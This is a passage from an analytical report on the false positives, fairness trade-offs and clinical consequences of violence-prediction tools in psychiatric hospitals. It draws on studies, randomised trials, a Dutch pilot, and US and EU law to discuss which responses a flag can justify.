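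These ratios run from under 3 for commitment to 28 or more for an assessment. This is roughly as it should be, since unneeded commitment does far more harm than an unneeded assessment. A hospital should therefore set a separate threshold for each action that a flag can trigger. It could begin with the method in a 2016 article by Vickers and colleagues, in which a urologist explains how many men he would biopsy to find one serious cancer. He says ten, can imagine colleagues going somewhat higher, and gives reasons why nobody should go above 20 or below five. A hospital could ask nurses, patients, former patients and people whom patients have assaulted a similar question: "How many people would you place under continuous observation to include one who would otherwise have attacked someone?" If the answers range from three to eight, the threshold should lie between 12.5% and 33%, and the hospital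 should use the tool for observation only if it has the highest net benefit across that whole range.

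## Counting false positives and finding out who they are

Among 1,000 patients, the nurse's software wrongly flags 190. If every flag led to three days of continuous observation, staff would spend 570 patient-days watching people who would not have attacked anyone, and 105 watching people who would have. The harm this does depends on how patients experience observation, and some other responses to a flag are much harsher.

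### What can follow a wrong flag

A patient under continuous observation stays within sight of staff at all times, even when showering or trying to sleep. Barnicot, Insua-Summerhayes and colleagues (2017), in *Staff and patient experiences of decision-making about continuous observation in psychiatric hospitals*, interviewed 28 patients and 31 staff in London. Only ten of the patients had been observed because of a risk to others, so the interviews are mostly about self-harm. Twenty-three patients considered observation a significant invasion of privacy, but 20 also recognised that it could stop people harming themselves or others. Some were glad of the company because their own urges frightened them. A patient who was never going to hurt anyone has the intrusion without that comfort. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a review, found only limited and mixed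 evidence that cameras and sensors, which might seem gentler, make wards safer.

Restraint and seclusion can harm patients. *Investigating the association of mechanical restraint with somatic harmful outcomes* cites reviews that describe deaths from asphyxia and cardiac arrest, and deep vein clots in up to 11.6% of mechanically restrained patients despite preventive treatment. Most of the evidence is case reports, so nobody can say how often restraint kills. Seclusion can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder and longer stays. The distress may also outlast the admission. *Mechanical restraint in inpatient psychiatric settings* describes a randomised trial in which restrained and secluded patients reported similar levels of coercion after four weeks. About 18 months later, the restrained patients gave significantly more negative ratings on six of nine items.

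Forced medication can make patients less willing to talk to staff. Several people interviewed for *Patients' experiences with coercive mental health treatment in Flexible Assertive Community Treatment* were reluctant to report psychotic symptoms because they feared forced medication. A man quoted in *Barriers and Enablers to Shared Decision Making in Psychiatric Medication Management* had learned to "hold back a little bit" to stay out of hospital. Some participants in *Increased autonomy with capacity-based mental health legislation in Norway* remained wary of seeking help after staff had medicated them by force and restrained them with belts. But some of the Canadians in *Backed into a Corner* were grateful for treatment they would have refused at the time. Interviews can't establish how common each reaction is. If patients do hide symptoms, both the psychiatrist and a model that reads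 clinical notes will have less information.

A label in the record can last much longer than any of these measures. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* (Foltz, Badolato and colleagues, 2025) describes a children's emergency department where a "high aggression risk" alert appears at every later visit, even if staff have since reassessed the child as low risk. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) found that patients with similar alerts in three Philadelphia emergency departments had fewer laboratory tests and scans, and more often left against medical advice or before seeing a clinician. The alert may not be the cause, since people who quarrel with staff may also be more likely to leave early. Still, more than half of the nurses interviewed for *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health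 Record Behavioral Flags* said that an alert made them approach a patient with caution, and some admitted treating flagged patients differently in a way they saw as negative.

Staff placed the Philadelphia alerts after behaviour they found threatening, whereas a classifier can flag someone who has done nothing threatening. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that alerts might expire after a year or so. A classifier's flag should expire much sooner. If it predicts violence over the next week, it should disappear from the screen when that week ends.

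### Whether restriction prevents violence or provokes it

In the London interviews, 26 of the 31 staff and 14 of the 28 patients said that continuous observation could increase a patient's risk. One reason they gave was that being watched and confined can make people angry and suspicious of staff, and so more aggressive. *The prevalence of constant supportive observations* (Lambert, Chu and colleagues, 2018) found that patients in secure services had more adverse incidents while under constant observation than at other times. We would expect the same pattern even if observation were harmless or helpful, because staff start it when they expect trouble.

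*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) provides better evidence, from involuntary hospitalisations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Which doctor is on duty when someone comes to an emergency department there for evaluation is largely a matter of chance, and some doctors hospitalise people more readily than others. Comparing the patients of doctors who hospitalise more readily with those of doctors who do so less readily therefore gives an estimate of the effect of hospitalisation on "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release.

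Over the next three months, hospitalisation raised the share of these patients charged with a violent crime by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%, and the share who died by suicide or overdose by 1.0 points, from a base of 1.1%. Among 1,000 such patients, that is 26 more people charged and ten more deaths. Emanuel and colleagues found that hospitalisation also reduced employment and earnings and increased the use of homeless shelters, which may explain part of the rise in charges and deaths.

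Judgment-call patients, whom only some doctors would hospitalise, resemble patients whose predicted risk is close to a hospital's threshold. Patients close to the threshold are the ones who gain or lose a flag when it moves. The result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise. It also doesn't directly concern delayed discharge, on which there is little good evidence, though a patient who stays in hospital longer than planned could lose his job or flat in the same way.

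### Who gets the wrong flags

The most detailed evidence comes from *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care*, a Toronto study that trained a random forest on the records of 17,703 patients over 42,719 days of observation. The model predicted aggressive incidents with an AUC of 0.81. Its false positive rate was higher for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men, for people brought in by police, and for people in unstable or supportive housing.

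The study's figures include sensitivity and F1 scores but no PPVs. These can be recovered, since F1 is calculated from PPV and sensitivity:

PPV = (F1 × sensitivity) ÷ (2 × sensitivity − F1)

The base rates in the last column then follow from the odds formula. All the figures are per day of observation.

| Patients | False positive rate | Sensitivity | PPV (calculated) | Base rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
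| White | 4.0% | 31% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Black | 6.9% | 28% | 14% | 4.0% |
| Middle Eastern | 8.0% | 38% | 17% | 4.2% |
| Women | 4.3% | 34% | 17% | 2.5% |
| Men | 5.4% | 32% | 17% | 3.3% |
| Came by themselves | 3.3% | 32% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Brought by police | 9.4% | 42% | 17% | 4.4% |
| Own their home | 3.3% | 29% | 18% | 2.5% |
| In supportive housing | 5.0% | 23% | 10% | 2.3% |
| In unstable housing or homeless | 8.3% | 46% | 15% | 3.2% |

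Among patients who did not become aggressive, Black patients were about 1.7 times as likely as white patients to be flagged. Yet a flag was about equally likely to be right for both groups. A vendor and a patients' group could therefore truthfully disagree about whether this model is fair, with the vendor citing the similar PPVs and the patients' group citing the unequal false positive rates.

Different base rates explain part of the gap. For patients brought in by police, whose base rate was higher, the model's sensitivity rose along with its false positive rate, as expected. Sensitivity was slightly lower for Black patients than for white patients, even though the model flagged a larger share of the Black patients who were not aggressive. Its AUC was 0.78 for Black patients and 0.82 for white patients. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but they suggest that the model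 also ranked Black patients by risk less accurately.

People in supportive housing may have the strongest grounds for complaint. Their calculated base rate was about the same as that of home owners, but their false positive rate was 1.5 times as high, and only about one flag in ten was correct. Each of these groups had few incidents, so the figures are rough. The figures for Middle Eastern patients are also rough, because only 37 of the 554 in the whole dataset had an incident.

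The clearest disparity in PRIME, the early warning system at the Waypoint Centre, was in missed events. Dolatabadi and colleagues found a recall of 0.16 for both Black and First Nations patients and 0.38 for white patients. At those rates, the system would miss 84 of every 100 adverse events among Black or First Nations patients and 62 of every 100 among white patients. Since the events include self-harm and suicide attempts, a missed event can mean that a patient in danger gets no help.

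Dolatabadi and colleagues did not publish false positive rates by race. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the AUCs of 0.69 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients would imply false positive rates of about 4% to 5% for both. The model would then wrongly flag Black patients about as often as white patients, but correctly flag them less than half as often. Dolatabadi and colleagues think the likely reason is that the training data included few Black or First Nations patients. The test data also included only 73 Black and 19 First Nations patients, so a few people with many incidents could have changed the recall considerably.

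### Why the error rates can't all be equal

A hospital might reasonably ask for a tool with the same PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect tool can meet that demand. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with one equation:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

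Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 30% in two groups of 1,000 patients, where the base rates of violence are 10% and 5%. In the first group, it finds 60 of the 100 violent patients. Because 30% of its flags are correct, it flags 200 patients in total, including 140 of the 900 non-violent patients, or 15.6%. In the second group, it finds 30 of the 50 violent patients and flags 100 in total, including 70 of the 950 non-violent patients, or 7.4%. Non-violent patients in the first group are about twice as likely to be flagged, only because more of the other patients in their group are violent.

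The equation came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for American defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that its PPV was about the same for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims were right. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the score could not have the same PPV for both groups and also the same false positive and false negative rates.

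Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for graded scores. They considered three conditions: that scores are calibrated within each group, that violent patients have the same average score in both groups, and that non-violent patients do too. The argument is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Call the average score of violent patients V and that of non-violent patients N. Then in each group

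base rate = (base rate × V) + (1 − base rate) × N

which rearranges to

odds of violence = N ÷ (1 − V)

If both groups have the same N and the same V, they must also have the same odds of violence, unless prediction is perfect. In that case N is 0 and V is 1, and the equation does not determine the odds. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the conditions nearly hold, either the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The proof applies to a psychiatrist's estimates as much as to a model's.

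A hospital therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. In the example with base rates of 10% and 5%, it has these choices:

- It can keep the PPV and sensitivity equal, and accept false positive rates of 15.6% and 7.4%.
- It can keep the PPV at 30% and bring the first group's false positive rate down to 7.4%, but sensitivity in that group then falls from 60% to 28%.
- It can use a tool with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, and accept PPVs of 40% and 24%.

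Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be the best choice in some cases where a flag brings a penalty. But they give staff a reason to treat the same result differently depending on the patient's group, an objection Kleinberg and colleagues raise about scores. The choice should depend on what a flag leads to. If it brings extra support, the group with low sensitivity loses out, as Black patients would with PRIME. If it brings a restriction, the burden on harmless patients is proportional to the false positive rate. If each flag led to three days of observation, the Toronto rates would mean about 21 days of observation for every 100 incident-free days among Black patients, and 12 among white patients.

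None of this excuses a model that works less well for one group. Better information about Black patients could both lower their false positive rate and raise the model's sensitivity for them, and a hospital should look for that improvement before debating which inequality is fairest.

### Whether the recorded base rates are biased

The argument so far depends on the recorded base rates being accurate, but staff decide what to record and may judge the same behaviour differently in different patients.

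Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) studied nurses' risk ratings over 12,650 stays by 7,424 patients in Toronto. False positives, meaning patients whom nurses rated high risk but who did not become violent, were more often male than female, and more often Black, Indigenous or Middle Eastern than white. These associations weakened or were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the other factors. Patients admitted by police still had about twice the risk of being a false positive compared with those who admitted themselves (risk ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.92 to 2.40). Housing and most diagnoses also remained associated with false positives. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), the ratings matched what happened in 76% of cases. The data behind the Toronto model suggest that rating everybody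 low risk would have matched in about 96%.

Race can still matter despite the adjusted results. If police bring in Black patients more often, and nurses treat a police escort as a warning sign, Black patients get more wrong ratings. The adjustment helps explain how the disparity arises, but it doesn't change the ratings patients received.

The risk ratio of 2.14 also doesn't prove that nurses overreact to a police escort. Where violence is more common, even an unprejudiced rater will usually make more wrong high-risk ratings, for the reason Chouldechova gives. In the Toronto model's data, 8.3% of patients brought in by police had an incident, compared with 1.7% of those who came by themselves. Some patients whom nurses rated high risk may also have stayed calm because the nurses acted on the rating.

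Like the researchers who built the model, Dharma and colleagues had to rely on incidents that staff recorded. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 50 who become violent, and staff record 45 of them in the first group but only 30 in the second. A tool with 60% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate flags 30 violent and 95 non-violent patients in each group, so its true PPV is 24% in both. The records show 27 correct flags in the first group and 18 in the second, for PPVs of 22% and 14%. The tool seems to work better in the group that staff watch more closely. A model trained on these records would also predict 50% more violent patients in that group, although both groups have the same number.

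There is some direct evidence that staff judge similar patients differently. Foltz and colleagues looked at 299 visits by young people who had a history of violence but no other aggressive behaviour on the assessment form. Social workers gave a high-risk flag in 32% of the visits by Black youths and 11% of those by white youths. The figure for white youths is based on three flags in 28 visits, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The social workers may also have known things that the form left out. Across all assessed visits, the figures were 20% for Black, 10% for white and 5% for Hispanic youths, so social workers did not flag every minority more often than white youths.

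A hospital can check its own records by removing identifying details from a sample of incident reports and asking outside staff to reclassify them. It can also compare groups on injuries that needed treatment, which leave less room for judgement than "threatening behaviour". If one group has many more minor incidents on record but no more injuries, the difference in base rates may come partly from how staff record incidents. Neither check will find incidents that nobody wrote down.

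### Counting errors once staff act on flags

False positives become hard to count once staff respond to flags, because some of the patients who stay calm would have been violent without the extra care.

Suppose that 20 of 100 flagged patients would have attacked someone if nobody had seen their flags, and that the extra care they receive because of the flags prevents half of these attacks. Ten patients are then violent, and the observed PPV is 10%. An auditor would count 90 false positives, but ten of these patients were flagged correctly and would have attacked someone without the extra care. If every flag were correct and the extra care prevented every attack, the observed PPV would be zero.

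The error can also go the other way. If observation angers some patients who would otherwise have been calm, their assaults turn false positives into apparently correct flags. Both effects fit in one formula:

observed PPV = true PPV × (1 − share prevented) + (1 − true PPV) × share provoked

Suppose care still prevents ten attacks, but observation provokes one in eight of the 80 otherwise harmless patients to attack someone. Those ten extra attacks bring the observed PPV back to 20%, the same as if the flags had done nothing, so the hospital's audit shows the tool performing as promised. If care prevented nothing and observation provoked the same ten attacks, the PPV would rise to 30% and the tool would appear to have improved.

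Retraining on such data can make the model worse. Suppose a group of patients has a true risk of 20%, and the extra care that flagged patients receive halves it. A model retrained on the new records will estimate their risk at 10%. If the threshold for flagging is 15%, these patients will no longer be flagged or receive the extra care, and their risk will return to 20%. Researchers call predictions that alter their own outcomes performative, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes getting unbiased data while a model is in use as a key challenge.

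### Silent trials, action logs and randomised flags

The simplest remedy is to count false positives in a silent trial, in which the software scores every patient but nobody on the ward sees the scores. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened. This measures the PPV under existing care, which a hospital needs to know before it buys the software. If the true PPV is about 16%, 200 flags are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. The nurse's software would produce that many from about 900 patients.

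Checking for differences between groups takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in Toronto, between false positive rates of 4.0% and 6.9%, a trial needs about 960 non-violent patients in each group. If one group makes up a tenth of admissions, the trial needs nearly 10,000 admissions. Several hospitals might have to pool their results, and a vendor with many customers is well placed to organise this.

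To learn how flags affect patients, which a silent trial can't show, the hospital needs to log each flag, whether anyone acted on it, and what they did and when, with the same details for unflagged patients. The log shows how many days of observation and episodes of restraint involved patients who were never violent, and which groups those patients belonged to. It also shows whether an assault came before or during a restriction. It can't show what would have happened if staff had acted differently, because staff do most for the patients who worry them most.

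Randomising the flags gets closer to an answer. The software scores everyone, but staff see the flag for only a random half of the patients who qualify for one. The other half receive ordinary care, and staff can still act on their own judgement. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls this unflagged half a hold-out set and notes that it may be difficult to arrange, for example when a model predicts death. A hospital could limit the randomisation to patients just above the threshold, for whom a flag is least certain to do more good than harm.

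Suppose that 400 patients qualify, and that 40 of the 200 whose flags are hidden from staff become violent, compared with 20 of the 200 whose flags staff can see. The true PPV is then about 20%, and showing the flags halved the violence, a reduction of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 17). This is a net effect, which could come from preventing ten attacks per 100 patients or from preventing 15 and provoking five. The hospital would therefore still need the log to look for assaults that began with a restriction.

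The effect of flags may change as staff get used to them or stop paying attention. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an algorithm that tests whether predictions are changing outcomes by intervening on a set number of cases, and it can be run repeatedly to monitor this. A ward could apply the idea by hiding a small random share of flags for as long as the tool is in use. Hiding one in ten of the flags from the nurse's software would give about 22 hidden flags per 1,000 patients, so a hospital would need roughly 9,000 patients to re-estimate the PPV to within five points.

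## Deciding what a flag may lead to

When the nurse's software flags a man on her ward, the chance that he will attack someone is about 16%. That is enough reason to talk to him, but a poor reason to lock him in a seclusion room. The hospital should decide in advance which responses a flag can justify, because staff who have just read "high risk" beside a name may fear blame if they do nothing.

### Ranking responses by their burden on the patient

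The threshold rule can show how often a flag must be right before each response does more good than harm:

PPV needed = burden of the response ÷ (harm of an assault × share of assaults prevented)

In the table, an ordinary assault counts as 100 units of harm. The burden is the average loss to a flagged patient, whether or not he would have been violent. All the burdens and shares are assumptions, which a hospital should replace with its own.

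| Response to a flag | Burden | Assaults prevented | PPV needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of treatment for drug use, or help with housing | 0.2 | 10% | 2% |
| Conversation with a nurse and a fuller assessment | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |
| Extra checks by ward staff | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| Three days of continuous observation | 10 | 40% | 25% |
| Transfer to a more secure ward | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Seclusion or forced medication | 40 | 60% | 67% |
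| Detention for the whole period of the prediction | 100 | 90% | Over 100% |

On these assumptions, a flag from the nurse's software could justify the first three responses but not continuous observation. Flags from the Dutch models that use clinical notes could justify continuous observation in the hospitals that trained them, where about a third of flags were right. Flags from the Utrecht model could not justify it in Rotterdam, where the model's PPV was 13%.

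In the last row, even a perfect forecast of an ordinary assault would not justify detention, because the hospital would impose 100 units of burden to prevent 90 units of harm. If a serious injury is ten times as bad as an ordinary assault, the PPV needed to justify detention falls to 11%. But serious injuries are also rarer, and in Buchanan's example of assaults with a weapon or serious injury, the PPV was only about 7%.

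The share of assaults prevented is the least certain number in the table, and halving it doubles the PPV needed. If observation provokes as many assaults as it prevents, no PPV is high enough to justify it.

Some responses to a flag may place no burden on the patient. Treatment may help a patient with a drug problem whether or not he would ever have been violent, so a service can offer it without predicting violence. The prediction matters only if there are too few treatment places and the service has to decide who goes first.

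Patients may still fear such an offer. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, some participants feared that staff would overreact to an alert by raising their medication or returning them to hospital. One said, "I just don't want to be sectioned again", meaning detained under mental health law. The study was about relapse, but a violence alert is likely to frighten people at least as much. A service that offers help after a flag should therefore promise not to treat a refusal as another sign of danger.

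### The dispute over risk categories

Some psychiatrists would stop sorting patients into high and low risk. Large and Nielssen (2011), in *Probability and loss*, define risk as insurers do, multiplying the probability of each possible loss by its size and adding the results. A violence score gives only the probability, and only for one kind of loss. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of shoving somebody and another has a 2% chance of stabbing somebody. If a stabbing is 50 times as bad as a shove, the second patient poses five times the risk, but a tool that predicts any assault will rank him far below the first.

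The same patient may also be at risk of suicide, which has different risk factors. Large and Nielssen cite their own meta-analyses, in which depressed mood was associated with less violence in first-episode psychosis but more suicide among inpatients. A ward that gives most attention to patients with high violence scores may therefore neglect some of those most likely to die by suicide.

Large and Nielssen also argue from the base rate of homicide by people with schizophrenia, which they put at one in 10,000 a year. Even with a tool that has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which they call outstanding, only one flag in 2,500 would be right. Suppose that detention prevents 90% of the killings. Detaining everyone flagged would then make sense only if one killing were as bad as holding about 2,800 people for a year. For killings of strangers, they say a hospital would have to detain 35,000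 people with schizophrenia for a year to possibly prevent one. (That figure fits the same tool if about 1% of the population has schizophrenia.)

They would base treatment without consent on whether the patient has the mental capacity to decide, as in the rest of medicine. They would have doctors discuss possible harms with patients who have capacity, and they cite a study in which patients predicted their own violence about as accurately as an actuarial score did. They accept that some patients are violent so regularly that a hospital must contain them, but a risk score adds nothing when the violence is already happening. They and their colleague Christopher Ryan have also argued for removing dangerousness from mental health law.

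In *Risk Assessment in Mental Health Care*, Szmukler and Rose argue that risk assessment has become so prominent anyway because of the moral outrage that follows certain tragedies and the assumption that a professional must have been at fault. They argue that the number of serious violent incidents can't explain it. A hospital that expects an inquiry after every killing has a motive to record risk categories even if doing so prevents no violence.

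Buchanan had already given the main reply in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*. As long as the law makes risk to others a ground for admission, somebody has to assess it, and should use the best method available. A test of capacity would also miss patients who understand their treatment and refuse it but may still be dangerous. And services that can't offer everything to everyone will still have to choose who gets what. Large and Nielssen themselves say that a clinician must choose a threshold for intervening whatever method he uses. Unless he records the category he puts each patient in, nobody can count his mistakes.

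This reply supports assessing risk, but not using labels such as "high risk". The nurse can't tell from that label what might happen or how likely it is. A note such as "about a one in six chance of an assault this week, most likely if he is refused leave" avoids much of Large and Nielssen's criticism.

#### Allocating help that does no harm

Whiting, Fazel and colleagues accept that only about one in five of OxMIV's flags was right in English early psychosis services. They conclude that any response to a flag must be non-harmful, and suggest help with drug and alcohol problems, psychotic symptoms, housing and staying in contact with services. They want the tool to add to clinical judgement, not replace it. They also point out that doctors in other fields act on risks of 10%, for example by offering statins to prevent heart disease.

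The comparison with statins is imperfect because much of the benefit of preventing violence goes to people other than the patient. A patient whose key worker starts visiting more often also may not know that a violence score is the reason, whereas patients know what a statin is for.

A service may also be able to identify the people to help without a score. Of the 1,145 people in the English study, 237 had misused drugs, and 52 of those (22%) were violent within a year. Offering drug treatment to all 237 would therefore have had the same PPV as OxMIV. It would have reached only 40% of the people who became violent, compared with 71% for OxMIV, but everyone offered it would have had the problem it treats. OxMIV's advantage is that it finds people with other needs, which helps only if the service has something useful to offer them.

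Whiting and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to link such tools to treatment. In a related field, the Government Office for Science's *Current evidence around the cause of violence-fixated individuals* (2026), a note of an expert meeting, found limited evidence that interventions work for people fixated on violence without a clear ideology. Most of these people are not known to be psychiatric patients, but a service that identifies one must also decide what to do next.

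#### Managing risk instead of forecasting it

Defenders of structured professional judgement say that its aim is to manage risk, not to forecast it. The assessor works out what has made this patient violent before and in which situations it could happen again, then plans for those situations. If the plan works, the patient is not violent and the "high risk" rating looks like a false positive. Defenders therefore do not see a low PPV as a criticism of the method. Buchanan gives this view some support by arguing that managing risk by means other than detention requires understanding how a patient's disorder leads to violence.

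Large and Nielssen reply that letting assessors weigh the factors freely may bring back the bias and lack of transparency that actuarial scores avoid, and that nobody has shown this approach to be better. The defence also applies only to the plan. If a hospital uses the final rating to refuse leave or delay discharge, it is using the rating as a forecast, and the patient is entitled to ask how often such forecasts are right. Trials are needed to test whether the plans prevent violence.

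#### Looking for bias and unmet need

The Toronto fairness study proposes using machine learning to find bias and unmet need instead of making yes-or-no predictions of aggression. For a developer, the high false positive rate among people in unstable housing is an error to reduce, but it could also lead a hospital to ask what happens to homeless patients between their arrival and their admission to the ward.

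This doesn't help a nurse who has to decide whom to check first tonight. A model that flags unmet need will also make mistakes, so it needs its own PPV, the share of flagged patients who have the need. Staff can correct those mistakes more easily than false predictions of violence, because they can ask a patient today whether he has somewhere to live but can't check whether he will hit someone next week.

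### Trials of whether assessment reduces violence

An accurate assessment prevents violence only if staff respond to it effectively. Three randomised trials have become the standard evidence on whether they do. All three tested assessments made by staff rather than by a machine learning model.

Abderhalden and colleagues ran the first trial, published in 2008, on Swiss acute wards. They randomly allocated four wards to a structured assessment and five to usual care, and also followed five wards that had asked for the assessment. Nurses scored each new patient twice a day for three days, using the Swiss version of the Brøset Violence Checklist. The original checklist covers six behaviours, such as confusion, irritability and verbal threats, and the Swiss version adds the nurse's overall impression.

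The form converted the total score, from 0 to 12, into plain frequencies. About one patient in ten with a score of 7 to 9 would attack somebody during the next shift, and about one in four with a score of 10 or more. The researchers suggested that staff discuss preventive measures for the first group and hold a team consultation about the second. These are light responses to PPVs of about 10% and 25%.

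| Events per 100 patient-days | Assessment wards, before | Assessment wards, after | Usual-care wards, before | Usual-care wards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe aggression | 1.33 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Physical attacks | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Coercive measures | 2.40 | 1.75 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

Severe aggression fell by 41% on the assessment wards and 15% on the usual-care wards, a difference the researchers reported as highly significant. Large and Nielssen think the difference was due to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. The assessment wards started with more violence and ended close to the level of the usual-care wards. Before the trial, the managers of all four assessment wards had called aggression a big problem, compared with 40% of managers on the usual-care wards.

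The published counts also give weaker support than the reported significance suggests. After allowing for the change on the usual-care wards, severe aggression fell by 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 56% fall to a 6% rise. The true interval must be wider, because the calculation treats every incident as independent when a few patients cause many of them. The evidence on coercive measures is a little stronger, with a relative fall of 34% (6% to 54% on the same assumption). Nothing suggests that assessment led staff to use more coercion.

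The second trial, published in 2011, included 597 patients on four acute wards in Rotterdam. After a ten-week baseline, the researchers randomly chose two wards to use the Brøset checklist and a short scale of functioning every day, and four other scales every week. Staff discussed the scores in their daily and weekly meetings. The other two wards used no risk assessment tool.

Over the next 30 weeks, aggressive incidents fell from 4.9 to 1.7 a week on the assessment wards and rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9, on the other wards. Time in seclusion fell from 138 to 54 hours a week on the assessment wards and from 99 to 72 on the others. The number of patients secluded did not fall relative to the other wards, so the reduction in hours came from shorter stays. The researchers suggest that daily scores helped staff notice when a secluded patient had calmed down. If so, low scores were useful as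 well as high ones, because they helped staff end seclusion sooner.

These are large effects from a small trial. Only 13 patients caused all 49 baseline incidents on the assessment wards, so one or two patients arriving or leaving could have changed the totals considerably. The nurses who scored the patients also recorded the incidents and knew which wards were using the new method. The share of involuntary admissions was also about twice as high on the assessment wards.

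The first two trials took place on wards, and the third in the community. In *Risk assessment and shared care planning in out-patient forensic psychiatry* (2013), Troquete, van den Brink and colleagues tested risk assessment combined with care plans that staff and patients drew up together. This combination had no effect on violent or criminal behaviour. The contrast with the first two trials is not surprising, because ward staff see a patient all day and can respond within minutes, whereas an outpatient team may not see him again for weeks.

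Later studies haven't settled the matter. *Aggression in Psychiatric Wards* (Hvidhjelm, Sestoft and colleagues, 2016) compared seven wards that introduced the Brøset checklist with eight others, using a partly random design. The odds of aggression were 45% lower with the checklist, but the confidence interval ran from 79% lower to 43% higher. Some wards had over 100 times as much aggression as others at the start, which makes a real effect hard to detect with only 15 wards.

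*Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability* describes a five-year trial of a structured judgement tool on eight forensic units, which started using it at different times in random order. The rate of mechanical restraint was 82% lower while units were using the tool, but the analysis covered only the 50 patients, out of 156, who had shown some aggression. Staff decide when to use restraint, so the result may reflect a change in their habits more than a change in patients' violence.

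Structured assessment on wards may therefore reduce violence and coercion, but the evidence is too weak to be sure. Machine learning has even less support. To complete a checklist, a nurse has to look at the patient and think about how he has changed since yesterday, and the Swiss researchers thought this extra awareness might explain part of the effect. Software that reads the notes overnight removes that step, so a vendor can't cite the checklist trials as evidence for it.

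### What Dutch staff did with flags they doubted

Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues (2024), in *Doubt or punish*, studied a pilot in the Netherlands in which two acute clinics used a violence algorithm instead of the checklist for three months. The hospital's data scientists had retrained an existing model, a random forest that used words in nurses' notes, to predict violence over the next 24 hours. Each morning the clinics received a spreadsheet that ranked all their patients by score, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a risk of violence. Nurses and psychiatrists were meant to discuss the scores at the morning handover.

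Carboni (2025), whose doctoral thesis includes the study, spent 50 hours observing in the clinics and found that staff did not use the scores in decisions at any point in the pilot. When a score differed from their view of a patient, they assumed the score was wrong. One nurse suspected that the algorithm was picking up "aggressive" from notes that said "not aggressive". He pointed to the patient at the top of that day's list, who had asked to be kept apart from the group, and said the request had nothing to do with violence.

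During the pilot, the algorithm flagged more than 500 patient-days, or five or six a day across the two clinics, on which nurses had given a Brøset score below 3, the level at which the checklist calls for plans to handle an attack. Nobody can say how many of these flags were wrong, because staff seldom reported incidents. Carboni describes a nurse who came back to the office, remarked that a new patient had just spat in his face, and carried on with his paperwork. The data scientist said that missing reports had also harmed the model's training, because the data repeatedly included notes about hitting and throwing with no incident on record.

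The nurses doubted for reasons beyond accuracy. They tried to find out why a patient was angry, and they knew that reporting a risk could lead to forced medication or isolation. They used similar judgment with the Brøset checklist. One patient received the maximum score of 6 after he kicked a door and threw an ashtray in separate incidents during a shift. The nurses considered this rebellion rather than aggression and went back to change the score.

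Carboni and colleagues conclude that acting before warning signs appear almost inevitably brings punitive attitudes into care. That seems right if a flag leads to sedation or isolation, but less so if it leads to a conversation. The hospital never agreed on a mild response that staff could accept even when they doubted the score. Without one, staff sensibly ignored the list, because their only other option was to intervene with five or six extra patients a day.

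If staff ignore every flag they doubt, they also lose the only benefit the software could have had, which is finding patients they have missed. A better rule would require the nurse only to see the patient and write down what she finds when a flag surprises her. Her notes would also show the developers which flags came from a misread "not aggressive".

### Law and clinical guidance

None of the laws or guidance described here sets a minimum PPV. They leave it to a judge, a clinician or the hospital to decide how many false positives are acceptable.

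In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a state must justify indefinite civil commitment by at least clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil cases and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court doubted that psychiatric evidence could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is likely to be dangerous.

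The standard of clear and convincing evidence applies to whatever the state's law says must be true, which is usually that the person is mentally ill and likely to cause harm. Lawyers sometimes put the standard at about 75%, but that is not a required PPV. At a base rate of 5%, a PPV of 75% would take a likelihood ratio of 57, about six times OxMIV's in Sweden. A state could prove very convincingly that a man has a 20% chance of violence. Whether 20% makes him "likely" to be violent is a separate question, and the Court gave no number for it. The American judges in the survey described earlier chose about 26% for a short commitment.

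Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The legislators don't seem to have had in mind models that predict any aggression on a ward over the next day, although an assault is also a crime. A model that predicts criminal convictions from personal characteristics is much closer to what the ban covers, and a hospital should take legal advice before using one.

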